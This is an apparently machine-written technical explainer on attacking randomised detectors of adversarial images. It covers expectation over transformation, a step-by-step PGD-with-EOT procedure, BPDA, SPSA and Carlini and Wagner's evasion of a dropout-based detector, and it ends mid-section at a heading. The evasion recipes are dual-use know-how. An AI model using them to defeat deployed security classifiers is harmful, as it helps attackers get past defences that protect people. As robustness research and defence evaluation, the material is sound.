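# Attacking randomised detectors of adversarial inputs: expected loss over the detector's noise, and the number of samples it takes

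## What is a randomised detector, and what counts as getting past it?

A randomised detector checks the inputs to a machine-learning model for deliberate tampering and uses random numbers in the check. Most protect image classifiers, and a few protect speech recognition systems, against inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The random numbers change from one check to the next, so an attacker cannot know exactly which test the detector will apply. The standard attack is to optimise the input against the detector's average behaviour, estimated from a finite number of random trials.

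An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. It is usually a neural network that computes one number, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest logit. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. Given one of its photographs of a ship, a classifier should return "ship". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call an altered input an adversarial example if it is close to a natural input and the classifier gets it wrong. For example, slightly changing the pixels in the ship photograph might make the classifier return "frog".

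The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, under a stated distance measure. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may then change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may shift all 3,072 values in the picture at once by up to 8 each. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures, so under an ℓ2 budget a big change at one pixel leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

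A detector computes a score for an image and flags the image as adversarial if the score is above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt an earlier detector, a second neural network that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their best version had a detection rate of 81%, but its false positive rate was 28%, which is too high for most uses. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

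In most of this work the attacker is white-box, meaning that she knows the classifier's weights, the detector and its threshold. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume she knows everything except the random values drawn during the check, and that she does know their distribution. In the ship example, she knows that the detector will add Gaussian noise of a certain strength, and she can generate as much of that noise as she likes, but she does not know which noise image the detector will add to her picture.

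### Why designers add noise

A fixed check gives a white-box attacker a definite function to optimise against. The inner-layer detector caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks, but Carlini and Wagner got past it by joining the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven classes, the eleventh being "adversarial". They set the logits so that the eleventh class won exactly when the detector would have flagged the picture. An ordinary attack on the joined function then only had to reach one of the other wrong classes, and it produced pictures that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The average ℓ2 change rose from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it, but people still could not tell the pictures from the originals by looking.

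Noise seems to remove that target. *MagNet* (2017) proposed a defence built on autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and rebuild it) and borrowed this reasoning from cryptography, where randomness makes a secret hard to compute. MagNet trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or each picture. If the attacker cannot predict the pick, and an adversarial example made for one autoencoder seldom works on another, she has to make her example work on the whole collection.

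Both conditions can hold and the defence can still be easy to beat. The attacker does not know the draw (the one random setting that the detector will use) but does know the collection it comes from, and attacking the whole collection may not be hard. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) counts eight autoencoders in MagNet's collection and conjectures that averaging gradients over all eight would add only a trivial amount of computation. MagNet's own evaluation did not include that attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) say it is commonly believed that randomness makes adversarial inputs harder to find, but argue that most published defences had too little randomness for this to hold.

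Detectors can also add noise for a reason unrelated to secrecy. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, conjectured that the usual attacks find fragile changes, which a little noise partly undoes, while a clean picture easily keeps its label. If so, a detector can add noise to a picture and use the effect to judge whether the picture is adversarial. The argument depends on whether an attacker can find adversarial examples that behave under noise as clean pictures do, and hiding the noise from her does not settle that.

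### Where the noise enters

Designers can add the noise to the input or inside the network. The log-odds detector of Roth and colleagues adds random noise to the picture and measures how the logits shift. The dropout detector, one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked, leaves the picture unchanged and runs it through the network many times with different units switched off at random. It flags the picture if the outputs disagree too much. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) likewise divides randomised classifiers into those with noise on the input and those with noise in the hidden layers.

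Randomness may instead decide which part or feature of the input the detector examines. MagNet's choice of autoencoder is one example. Another is a speech detector that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. It transcribes a whole recording, transcribes the opening portion separately, and compares the second transcript with the start of the first. In a clean recording the two nearly match. The randomised version picks the length of the opening portion uniformly at random between 20% and 80% of the recording, so the attacker does not know where that portion will end.

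Some designs make a random choice once and keep it secret. Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, took a network that recognises resized photographs and kept only a random subset of its 1,728 internal features, chosen by a secret key. Under one standard attack, a detector that used all the features recognised 31.5% of the attacked pictures, while detectors that used a random ten recognised 68.0% on average. Accuracy without any attack fell from 98.0% to 95.0%. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly proposes encrypting a file's bytes under a secret key before they reach the model, because attackers can often guess the usual preprocessing steps.

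A keyed detector of this sort gives the same input the same verdict every time and protects only while its key stays secret, whereas a detector that draws fresh noise for every check has no key to steal. Barni and colleagues also tested an attacker much weaker than a white-box one, since it targeted the original network and did not know that features had been selected. Their gains are therefore weak evidence of how a detector with fresh noise would perform against an attacker who knows the noise distribution.

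### One draw or many

A detector can base its verdict on one draw or combine several, and this choice affects how often it flags an altered input. For example, suppose the altered ship scores 0 on nine draws in ten and 5 on the tenth, with the threshold at 1. A detector that uses a single draw flags the ship in 10% of runs. One that averages the score over ten draws flags it in about 7% of runs, and one that averages over a hundred draws flags it in fewer than one run in a thousand, because the long-run average of 0.5 is below the threshold. If the ship instead scores 5 on three draws in ten, the long-run average is 1.5. The single-draw detector then flags it in 30% of runs, and the hundred-draw detector in about 98%. With enough draws, averaging gives nearly the same verdict on every run, and that verdict depends on whether the long-run average is above the threshold.

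Averaging over more draws reduces the randomness, and in the limit removes it. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, note that a classifier's average output over all possible draws is a deterministic function of the picture, even though nobody can compute it exactly. Their defence cleans a picture with a long random process before classifying it. With about 10 draws, many pictures changed label from run to run, but with about 150 the same pictures were consistently classified correctly. Borderline pictures need the most draws, because their average is so close to the boundary that a small error in the estimate changes the label.

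Hill and colleagues conclude that a fair test should target the deterministic average, and that an attacker should not count a few unlucky draws as success. That holds if the defence actually runs 150 draws per picture, but many run fewer. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, uses one random mask per check. When Tramèr and colleagues classified the same inputs several times, they found a non-negligible chance that a bad mask alone produced a wrong label. If a system is deployed this way, the variation between runs is part of its behaviour, and an attacker may fairly exploit it.

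The number of draws varies widely among published defences. Gao and colleagues list typical settings of 1 draw for defences with little randomness, 30 for some with more, and 500 or above for the most heavily randomised. Roth and colleagues used 256 draws for each of several kinds of noise, then took a majority vote across the kinds. Extra draws take computing time at every check, whether the input is clean or adversarial, but they can also improve accuracy. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) studied classifiers that return the most common label over many noisy copies of a picture and abstain when the vote is unclear. Their accuracy under attack rose with the number of copies, because they abstained less often.

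A randomised detector's result depends on how it combines draws as well as how many it takes. Besides majority votes and averaged logits, Gao and colleagues describe a "match all" rule, which rejects an input unless every draw gives the same label. More draws make this rule stricter. If each draw independently returns "frog" with probability 0.99, the altered ship passes as a frog about 74% of the time with 30 draws and less than 1% of the time with 500. The rule also rejects more clean pictures as the number of draws grows, so Gao and colleagues call it too strict to use.

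### The attacker's problem

Let x be the clean picture, y its true label, c the classifier, ε the perturbation budget and τ the threshold. Let r stand for everything random in one check: a single noise image if the detector uses one draw, the whole batch if it uses many. Write s(x′, r) for the score that the detector then gives to an altered picture x′. The attacker looks for an x′ that satisfies

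‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ y

and that has a low probability of being flagged,

P(x′) = Pr( s(x′, r) > τ ),

where the probability runs over r alone. If the noise also affects the label, as it does when the classifier itself is random, she needs both events in the same run, and the quantity to raise is the probability that the label is wrong and the score stays at or below τ.

For a fixed detector, P(x′) is either 0 or 1, so an altered picture either gets past or does not. With noise, P(x′) can take any value in between, so anyone claiming success has to state the threshold they are using. The false positive rate is one sensible threshold. If the detector flags the altered ship no more often than it flags clean photographs, a flag doesn't help the operator tell the two apart.

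The attacker cannot easily minimise P directly. On any one draw the verdict is a step: a tiny change to the pixels almost always leaves it as it was, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction in which to move. The same is true of a count of flags over a finite number of draws. Attackers therefore choose a surrogate loss ℓ, a function of the score that falls gradually as the score falls. One simple choice is ℓ(s) = max(0, s − τ), the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. They can then average in two places. Averaging the loss gives the expected loss,

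L(x′) = E( ℓ( s(x′, r) ) ),

where E denotes the mean over r. Averaging the score first, and applying the loss afterwards, gives the loss on the expected score,

M(x′) = ℓ( E( s(x′, r) ) ).

P, L and M all differ for the ship that scores 0 on nine draws in ten and 5 on the tenth. A single-draw detector flags it with probability P = 0.1. The loss is 4 on the bad draw and 0 on the others, so the expected loss is L = 0.4. The expected score is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so M = 0. An attacker who tracked only M would conclude that she had finished, even though a single-draw detector would still catch her one time in ten. She would be right against a detector that averages a great many draws, because its average would stay close to the expected score.

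Work on noisy classifiers has separated these quantities more carefully than work on detectors has. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) gives separate estimates for the average loss over noisy copies, the average class probability, and the fraction of copies that vote for each class. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) distinguishes a "soft" expectation over the model's outputs from a "hard" one over its decisions. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that an attack on such a classifier uses the soft version because the vote, when estimated from samples, is not differentiable in practice. The attacker instead averages the probability of the correct class over the noise and tries to increase minus the logarithm of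 that average, an objective with the form of M.

Attack papers often use the name expectation over transformation (EOT) for more than one of these objectives. Gao and colleagues define it as averaging the gradient of the loss over draws, which minimises L. Hill and colleagues average the logits first and differentiate the loss of that average, which minimises M. L and M coincide when the loss is a straight-line function of the score, but most losses in use are not. P, L and M can have different minimisers, so the picture within the budget that minimises L or M may still be more likely to be flagged than another picture the attacker could have chosen.

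## How is an expected loss minimised from random draws?

To lower the expected loss L(x′) by gradient descent, an attacker needs its gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes with each colour value. There are usually too many possible draws to compute this gradient exactly, but she can estimate it by averaging the gradients of the loss for individual random draws.

### Why averaging gradients works

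Write h(x′, r) = ℓ( s(x′, r) ) for the loss on a single draw, and p(r) for the probability density of the noise. Then

∇L(x′) = ∇ ∫ h(x′, r) p(r) dr = ∫ ∇h(x′, r) p(r) dr = E( ∇h(x′, r) ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the colour values of x′. The second equality moves the gradient inside the integral, and it is the only step that needs justifying. If it holds, the attacker can take m independent draws and compute the empirical mean

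ĝ = (1/m) ( ∇h(x′, r₁) + … + ∇h(x′, rₘ) ).

Each term has mean ∇L(x′), so ĝ has the same mean for any number of draws, even one. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls such an estimate unbiased. An estimate from a single draw can still be far off, and more draws bring it closer. If an attacker wants to minimise M instead, she averages the scores before applying ℓ, and her estimate is generally biased unless ℓ is a straight line.

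A slope is the limit of the change in h divided by the change in a colour value, as the change in the colour value shrinks to zero. Suppose that h has a gradient at x′ for almost every draw r, and that on each draw the size of this ratio never exceeds some number C(r), which has a finite mean. The attacker then gets the same answer whether she takes the limit before or after averaging over the draws. This follows from the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about limits of integrals.

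*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a working rule for when the gradient can be moved inside the expectation: the function must be continuous, but it need only be differentiable almost everywhere. In practice, jumps therefore cause problems but kinks do not. Many networks have kinks because they use ReLU units, which return max(0, u) and so have a kink at zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that these networks can break a requirement of the usual textbook theorem, that h be differentiable throughout a neighbourhood for almost every draw. The paper applies dominated convergence directly instead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) says that neural networks are smooth enough, without addressing this difficulty.

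The derivation also assumes that p(r) stays the same whatever picture the attacker submits. Gaussian noise added to the pixels meets this condition, and so does ordinary dropout. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off units inside a network with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs, does not, because changing the picture changes the probabilities. The full gradient then has an extra term:

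∇L(x′) = E( ∇h(x′, r) ) + E( h(x′, r) ∇ log p(r | x′) ).

A plain average of sampled gradients estimates only the first term. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence with a plain sum of ten sampled gradients at each step, and still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). An incomplete gradient can therefore be enough to break a defence, but a failed attack that uses one is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack that uses the full gradient.

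### From a printed turtle to randomised defences

Expectation over transformation was first used to make adversarial objects, with no defence to defeat. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier would label "rifle" from any viewpoint. Earlier adversarial pictures often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, so the team treated viewpoint, lighting, camera noise and printing errors as random draws. They maximised the average log-probability of "rifle" over those draws, minus a penalty for visible changes to the turtle's surface. The classifier labelled the printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and gave a correct label in 2.

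They also altered 1,000 flat photographs and tested each one under 1,000 new random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier returned the label they had chosen 96.4% of the time.

A defence that randomly resizes or blurs a picture changes it in roughly the way a moving camera changes the image of the turtle, so Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging against randomised defences in their later work on obfuscated gradients. For a randomised detector and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, PGD with EOT runs as follows.

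1. Start from the clean picture x, or from a random picture within ε of it.
2. Generate m independent draws from the detector's noise distribution.
3. For each draw, run the current picture x′ through the classifier and the detector and compute the gradient of the loss. The loss is the detector's surrogate loss plus a term that is low when the classifier returns a wrong label.
4. Average the m gradients.
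5. Move each colour value by a small fixed amount α, up or down, whichever the averaged gradient indicates will lower the loss.
6. Clip each colour value so that it stays within ε of its original value and inside the valid range.
7. Throw the draws away and go back to step 2, until k steps are complete.
8. Run the finished picture through the detector on new draws and count the flags.

The attack computes k × m gradients, and Gao and colleagues use this total to compare attacks of different designs in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. With m = 1, the attack is ordinary PGD against a detector that changes at every step. Gao and colleagues found that this worked against most of the published defences they retested, if they ran more steps with a smaller α. They describe this as an "implicit expectation across iterations", because much of the noise cancels over many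 small steps without explicit averaging. Mucsányi and colleagues, however, say that such an attack would not work, because the gradients from single draws are too noisy.

Averaging within a step seems to help against some defences. *DRIFT* (2025) proposed a defence with random filters and attacked it with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 at 8/255. But the number of steps stayed the same, so the attack with 20 draws took four times as much computation as the one with 5. We can't tell from this experiment whether four times as many steps with 5 draws each would have worked as well.

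### A detector with two settings

To see what averaging achieves, suppose the attacker controls a single number x and the detector's score is (x − θ)², where θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The detector draws θ once per check and flags x if the score is above 2. The attacker uses the score itself as the surrogate loss.

An attacker who optimises against θ = +1 alone minimises (x − 1)² and stops at x = 1, where the gradient 2(x − 1) is zero. Her score there is 0 when the detector draws +1 and (1 + 1)² = 4 when it draws −1, so the detector flags her half the time.

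The expected loss averages the two cases:

L(x) = ½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1.

The expected loss, x² + 1, is smallest at x = 0, where the score is 1 on either draw and the detector never flags the attacker. The gradients for the two draws, 2(x − 1) and 2(x + 1), average to 2x, which is the slope of x² + 1. This agrees with the derivation above. At x = 1 the average gradient is 2, so gradient descent would move x back towards zero.

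She evades the detector on both draws if x is between −0.414 and 0.414 (the exact limit is √2 − 1), because the score then stays at or below 2. If x is farther from zero than that, the detector catches her on one of the two draws, and once x is more than 2.414 from zero, it catches her on both.

The example also shows why PGD should average the gradient over draws before taking its sign. At x = 0.5, the gradient is −1 if θ = +1 and 3 if θ = −1. The average is 1, so x should fall. If an attacker instead uses the sign of one draw's gradient at each step, x moves up or down by α with equal chance and wanders instead of settling at zero.

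### Fresh draws or a fixed set

The steps above use new draws each time, which statisticians call stochastic approximation. The alternative, sample average approximation, is to generate K draws at the start and minimise the average loss over them. *VISA* (2024) stresses that these draws stay fixed for the whole optimisation.

With a fixed set of draws, the attacker minimises a function that has no randomness. If the average loss falls from one step to the next, the picture has improved on those K draws, whereas with fresh draws the loss may have fallen only because the new draws were easier. She can also use optimisers that work poorly with noisy gradients. *VISA* reports that fixed draws combined with a second-order optimiser (one that uses curvature as well as slope) saved computation and converged more reliably on a different problem, fitting approximate probability distributions. As K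 grows, the best solution on the fixed set approaches the best solution for the true average, a known result that *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025) states for problems with discrete choices. However, gradient descent on a neural network may not find the best solution on the fixed set.

The attacker risks fitting the particular draws she has. *A Retrospective Approximation Approach for Smooth Stochastic Optimization* (2021) describes such solutions as "biased towards" the chosen sample. In the two-setting example, the x that minimises the average score over K fixed draws is the mean of the K values of θ. The chance that all K have the same sign is 2^(1 − K), which is 6.25% for K = 5. When this happens, the attacker ends up at x = 1 or x = −1, as she would with a single draw. A four-to-one split gives x = 0.6 or x = −0.6, which is also outside the safe range,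 and the less common sign then produces a score of 1.6² = 2.56.

| Signs of the five draws | Chance | Resulting x | Average score on the five draws | True average score | Share of checks that flag x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 6.25% | ±1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Four to one | 31.25% | ±0.6 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 50% |
| Three to two | 62.5% | ±0.2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0% |

Minimising over five fixed draws therefore fails 37.5% of the time, and over twenty about 4% of the time. The table also shows that the worst solutions look best on the draws that produced them. An attacker who judged her work by the average score on her five draws would be most confident at x = 1, where the detector catches her half the time. Testing on new draws would reveal the problem.

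One real defence randomly resizes a picture and pads it with zeros before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with a small ensemble of fixed resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues concluded that the ensemble attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. With EOT they reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted a success only if the classifier got a picture wrong ten times out of ten. The 32.8% is the designers' figure for their own attack, so the fixed patterns may not explain the whole gap.

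Fresh draws avoid this kind of overfitting, but the noise in each step can keep the attack from settling. In the example, ordinary gradient descent with one fresh draw per step and a step size of 0.5 sets x to the latest θ, so x keeps jumping between +1 and −1. With a step size of 0.05, x ends up moving around zero at a typical distance of 0.23, and is usually but not always inside the safe range. If the step size at step t is 1/(2t), x equals the mean of all the draws so far, so in this simple case t fresh draws give the same answer as a fixed set of t.

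*Finite-sample guarantees for data-driven forward-backward operator methods* (2025) describes other ways to make an optimisation with fresh draws converge. One is to increase the number of draws over the course of the optimisation. Another is to use a single draw for most steps and a large batch occasionally. According to the paper, fresh-draw methods need fewer samples per step than fixed-set methods but usually need stronger assumptions about the problem.

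Theory gives some reason to prefer fresh draws when each draw takes a lot of compute. For convex problems, where any local minimum is a global one, *Stochastic Approximation versus Sample Average Approximation for population Wasserstein barycenters* (2020) compares how many draws each scheme needs for a given accuracy. Under minimal assumptions, the known guarantee for a fixed set requires n times as many draws as the guarantee for fresh draws, where n is the number of variables (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture). The gap nearly disappears if the loss curves upwards enough in every direction, which adding a quadratic penalty can ensure. Neural-network losses are not convex, so the result does not predict a factor of 3,072 for them, but it is a reason to be cautious about fixed sets.

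An attacker can also mix the schemes. Rendering a new pose of the 3D turtle took a lot of computation, so Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and kept up to 80% of each batch for the next step. Each step after the first therefore needed at least 8 new poses, which adds up to at least 832 different poses over 100 steps.

### When the check has a jump in it

The gradient identity fails when the loss jumps, as the raw verdict does at the threshold. Suppose a detector adds standard Gaussian noise z to x and flags the input if x + z is above zero. The probability of a flag rises smoothly with x, with a slope of about 0.4 at x = 0, but every sampled gradient is zero. Their average is therefore zero too, no matter how many draws are taken.

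Here the attacker would at least notice that she has no gradient. A loss that mixes smooth parts with jumps is more misleading. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives the example of maximising the mean of

−½u² + (1 if z + u ≥ 0, otherwise 0),

where z is again a standard Gaussian number. The sampled gradient is −u, which is zero at u = 0, so an optimiser that starts there stays there. The sampled gradient misses the contribution of the jump. The true gradient at u = 0 is about 0.4, and the maximum is near u = 0.37.

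The surrogate max(0, s − τ) avoids this problem at the detector's final threshold because it has a kink there but no jump. An attacker who wants something closer to the flag probability can use the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−v)), with v set to a multiple of s − τ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* derives this function as a smooth replacement for a step. A larger multiple matches the detector's real verdict more closely but narrows the range around the threshold where the slope is large enough to be useful.

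Jumps earlier in the check are harder to handle. A detector may round the pixels, compress the picture as a JPEG, or replace patches of it with patches from other photographs. Backpropagation computes a network's gradient by running the input forward through every layer, then multiplying the layers' derivatives together from last to first. A single rounding step with a derivative of zero therefore makes the gradient zero for everything before it.

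### A stand-in on the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for these cases. The attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If the operation changes the picture only a little, as mild JPEG compression does, the stand-in can be the identity function, and the attacker backpropagates as if the operation weren't there. This special case is called the straight-through estimator.

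Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in. This defence turns each colour value into a row of ones followed by zeros. On a ten-place scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden change from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, but only on the backward pass. With perturbations limited to 0.031, an attack by the defence's designers had left accuracy at 50%, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. They found that using a stand-in on both passes worked much less well or not at all, because the attack then optimises against a defence that differs from the real one.

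An attacker can also combine BPDA with EOT by generating m draws, running the real random operation for each, backpropagating through the stand-in, and averaging the gradients. Athalye and colleagues used this combination on defences that randomly delete pixels or rebuild the picture from patches, and brought the strongest of them to 0% accuracy. Increasing m reduces the error that comes from the draws, but not the bias that comes from the stand-in. A straight-through gradient is biased in general, as *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes, because the backward pass differentiates a different computation from the one the forward pass runs.

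The error from approximating gradients can be large enough to reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied BaRT, a defence that applies a random sequence of image transformations. BaRT's designers had attacked it with BPDA, using small neural networks that they had trained to imitate the transformations. To compare BPDA with exact gradients, Sitawarin and colleagues built a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations. Its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 26% under the attack with exact gradients. BPDA reduced accuracy only to 65% with the trained networks, but to 41% with the identity function, which ignores the transformations when computing gradients.

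They suggest several causes. Each pixel that an imitating network produces can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not imitate cropping, which moves pixels much further in images 224 pixels wide. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks had learned from untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack, and one bad approximation in a chain of transformations can ruin the whole gradient. On the full version of BaRT, using exact gradients where they existed and BPDA elsewhere reduced accuracy to 25%, compared with 52% for BPDA alone. An attacker should therefore approximate only the operations that lack exact gradients.

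### Gradients from score differences

The attacker can also do without backpropagation and measure how the score changes when she changes the picture. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a method called SPSA. It picks a random direction v in which every colour value goes up or down by one unit, takes a small step δ both ways, and computes

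( f(x′ + δv) − f(x′ − δv) ) / (2δ),

which estimates the slope of the loss f along v. Multiplying by v turns this into an estimate of the full gradient, and averaging over many directions improves it. Against the random resizing defence, SPSA reduced accuracy from 36%, under the defence's original style of evaluation, to below 1%, with a budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

With a randomised detector, the two evaluations should use the same draw of θ. In the two-setting example at x = 0.5 with δ = 0.01, the true average gradient is 1. If both evaluations use the same θ, the estimate is −1 or 3. If they use different ones, it is 101 or −99. All four average to 1, so the estimate is unbiased, but the mismatched pairs make it almost useless without a great deal of averaging. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) derives the same effect for a defence that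 randomly switches between two similar functions. The estimate includes the gap between the functions divided by the step size, so smaller steps make the effect worse.

A white-box attacker avoids this by running her own copy of the detector and reusing the random numbers. An attacker who can only query a remote system cannot control the draws, so she has to average repeated answers. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this averaging against several randomised classifiers, using a 1,000-step attack with up to ten queries per candidate picture, for a total of 10,000 queries. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier defence and about 70% against two others.

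If the detector adds Gaussian noise directly to the pixels, the attacker can even estimate the gradient of the flag probability P from yes-or-no verdicts. Let the noise image be σz, where σ is its strength and z is standard Gaussian noise. Then

∇P(x′) = E( F z ) / σ,

where F is 1 if the detector flags the noisy picture and 0 if it does not. Noise images that trigger a flag point, on average, in the direction that makes flags more likely, and the attacker moves the other way. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) reviews this family of estimators, which differentiate the density of the noise and never the function itself. Hard thresholds are therefore no obstacle, and the estimate is unbiased. The price is high variance. If the detector flags one noisy copy in a thousand, 999 of every thousand terms in the average are zero, and the attacker has to learn the direction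 from the few that remain.

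## How was the dropout detector defeated?

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector that uses dropout by averaging a loss over random draws. This seems to be the first attack on a detector to do so. They had earlier tried to minimise the detector's score directly, but the detector still caught most of their pictures.

Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting. But in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) left it on while checking pictures. They relied on a mathematical result showing that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps many functions that fit the training data and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. They assumed that adversarial pictures lie away from natural ones, where those functions should disagree more.

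Let F_r(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network returns for picture x under dropout mask r. The detector runs L masks and computes

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ F_r(x)‖²,

where both sums run over the L masks and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. This is the variance of each class probability, added up over the classes. (With few masks, it comes out too low on average.) The detector flags the picture if U(x) is above a threshold τ.

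The table gives made-up outputs for three masks, with the probabilities in the order ship, frog, truck.

| Picture | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | U(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ship | (0.95, 0.05, 0) | (0.90, 0.10, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.003 |
| Altered ship, weak attack | (0.10, 0.90, 0) | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | 0.093 |
| Altered ship, strong attack | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | (0.10, 0.90, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.003 |

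In the second row, the squared lengths are 0.82, 0.68 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.673. The average output, (0.3, 0.7, 0), has a squared length of 0.58, so the difference is 0.093. With τ = 0.02, the detector flags only this picture. The third picture gets the wrong label under every mask, but its U(x) is the same as the clean ship's, because U(x) measures only whether the outputs agree.

Feinman and colleagues had already seen this happen. They ran two versions of an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the altered picture had a higher U(x) than the original in 83.4% of cases. When the attack continued well past that point, U(x) was higher in only 4.0% of cases. They combined U(x) with a second score, which compares a picture's internal features with those of training pictures, and the combination still detected the second version well.

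### Why the first attack failed

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the dropout detector with L = 30 and τ = 0.02, and found that L made little difference above 20. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the detector caught 96% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. They then ran their own stronger attack on the classifier, without trying to evade the detector. The detector caught 75% of the resulting adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

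Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, instead of working within a fixed budget. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t, −κ ).

The constant c weights the label against the size of the change, and the attack finds a good value for it by binary search. The margin κ is how far class t must lead the other classes before the loss stops falling.

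To evade the detector as well, they first reused the joined function that had worked against the inner-layer detector. They gave its extra "adversarial" class the logit

(1 + U(x) − τ) · (largest ordinary logit),

which wins exactly when U(x) is above τ. If the largest ordinary logit is 10, for example, the second picture in the table gets an "adversarial" logit of 10.73. An attack that found another winning class would also have passed the detector, but the detector still caught 60% of the pictures this attack produced.

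They traced the failure to a mismatch of scales between U(x), which is a function of probabilities, and the rest of the objective, which uses logits. By their account, probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during an attack and logits over about one, so no single value of c works throughout. In a two-class network, for instance, a probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of logit, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999.

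The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by correcting only the scale, for example by measuring the variance of the logits. Their next attack instead changed both the scale and the goal.

### Averaging over fixed masks

For the second attack, they sampled K dropout masks and kept them fixed, which gave K deterministic networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K. They then replaced the loss with

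ℓ′(x′) = ℓ_Z₁(x′) + … + ℓ_Z_K(x′),

where each term is the ordinary misclassification loss on one network. They call this an average although the formula is a sum, but the two differ only by a factor of K, which the search for c absorbs. This is the fixed-set scheme described earlier, and each step needs K gradients. Section 6.1 of the paper, which describes the attack, gives no value for K, so its computing cost is unknown.

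The attack fooled the detector 98% of the time, even though its loss doesn't contain U(x). Carlini and Wagner reasoned that if the network returns the label t under enough dropout masks, it will return t under almost any new mask too, and U(x) will be small because the outputs are similar.

If every mask gives "frog" a probability of at least 0.9, the detector with τ = 0.02 never flags the picture. U(x) is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean, and the mean is the point that minimises this average. U(x) is therefore at most the outputs' average squared distance from the output that gives "frog" probability 1. An output that gives "frog" probability p is at a squared distance of at most 2(1 − p)² from that point, so if p is at least 0.9 for every mask, U(x) is at most 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

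U(x) can be high even when every mask produces the same label. If "frog" has a probability of 0.55 under half the masks and 0.95 under the other half, and "ship" has the rest, U(x) is 0.08. The margin κ can prevent this because, with ten classes, a lead of 4.4 logits over each of the others guarantees a probability of at least 0.9.

### The price in distortion

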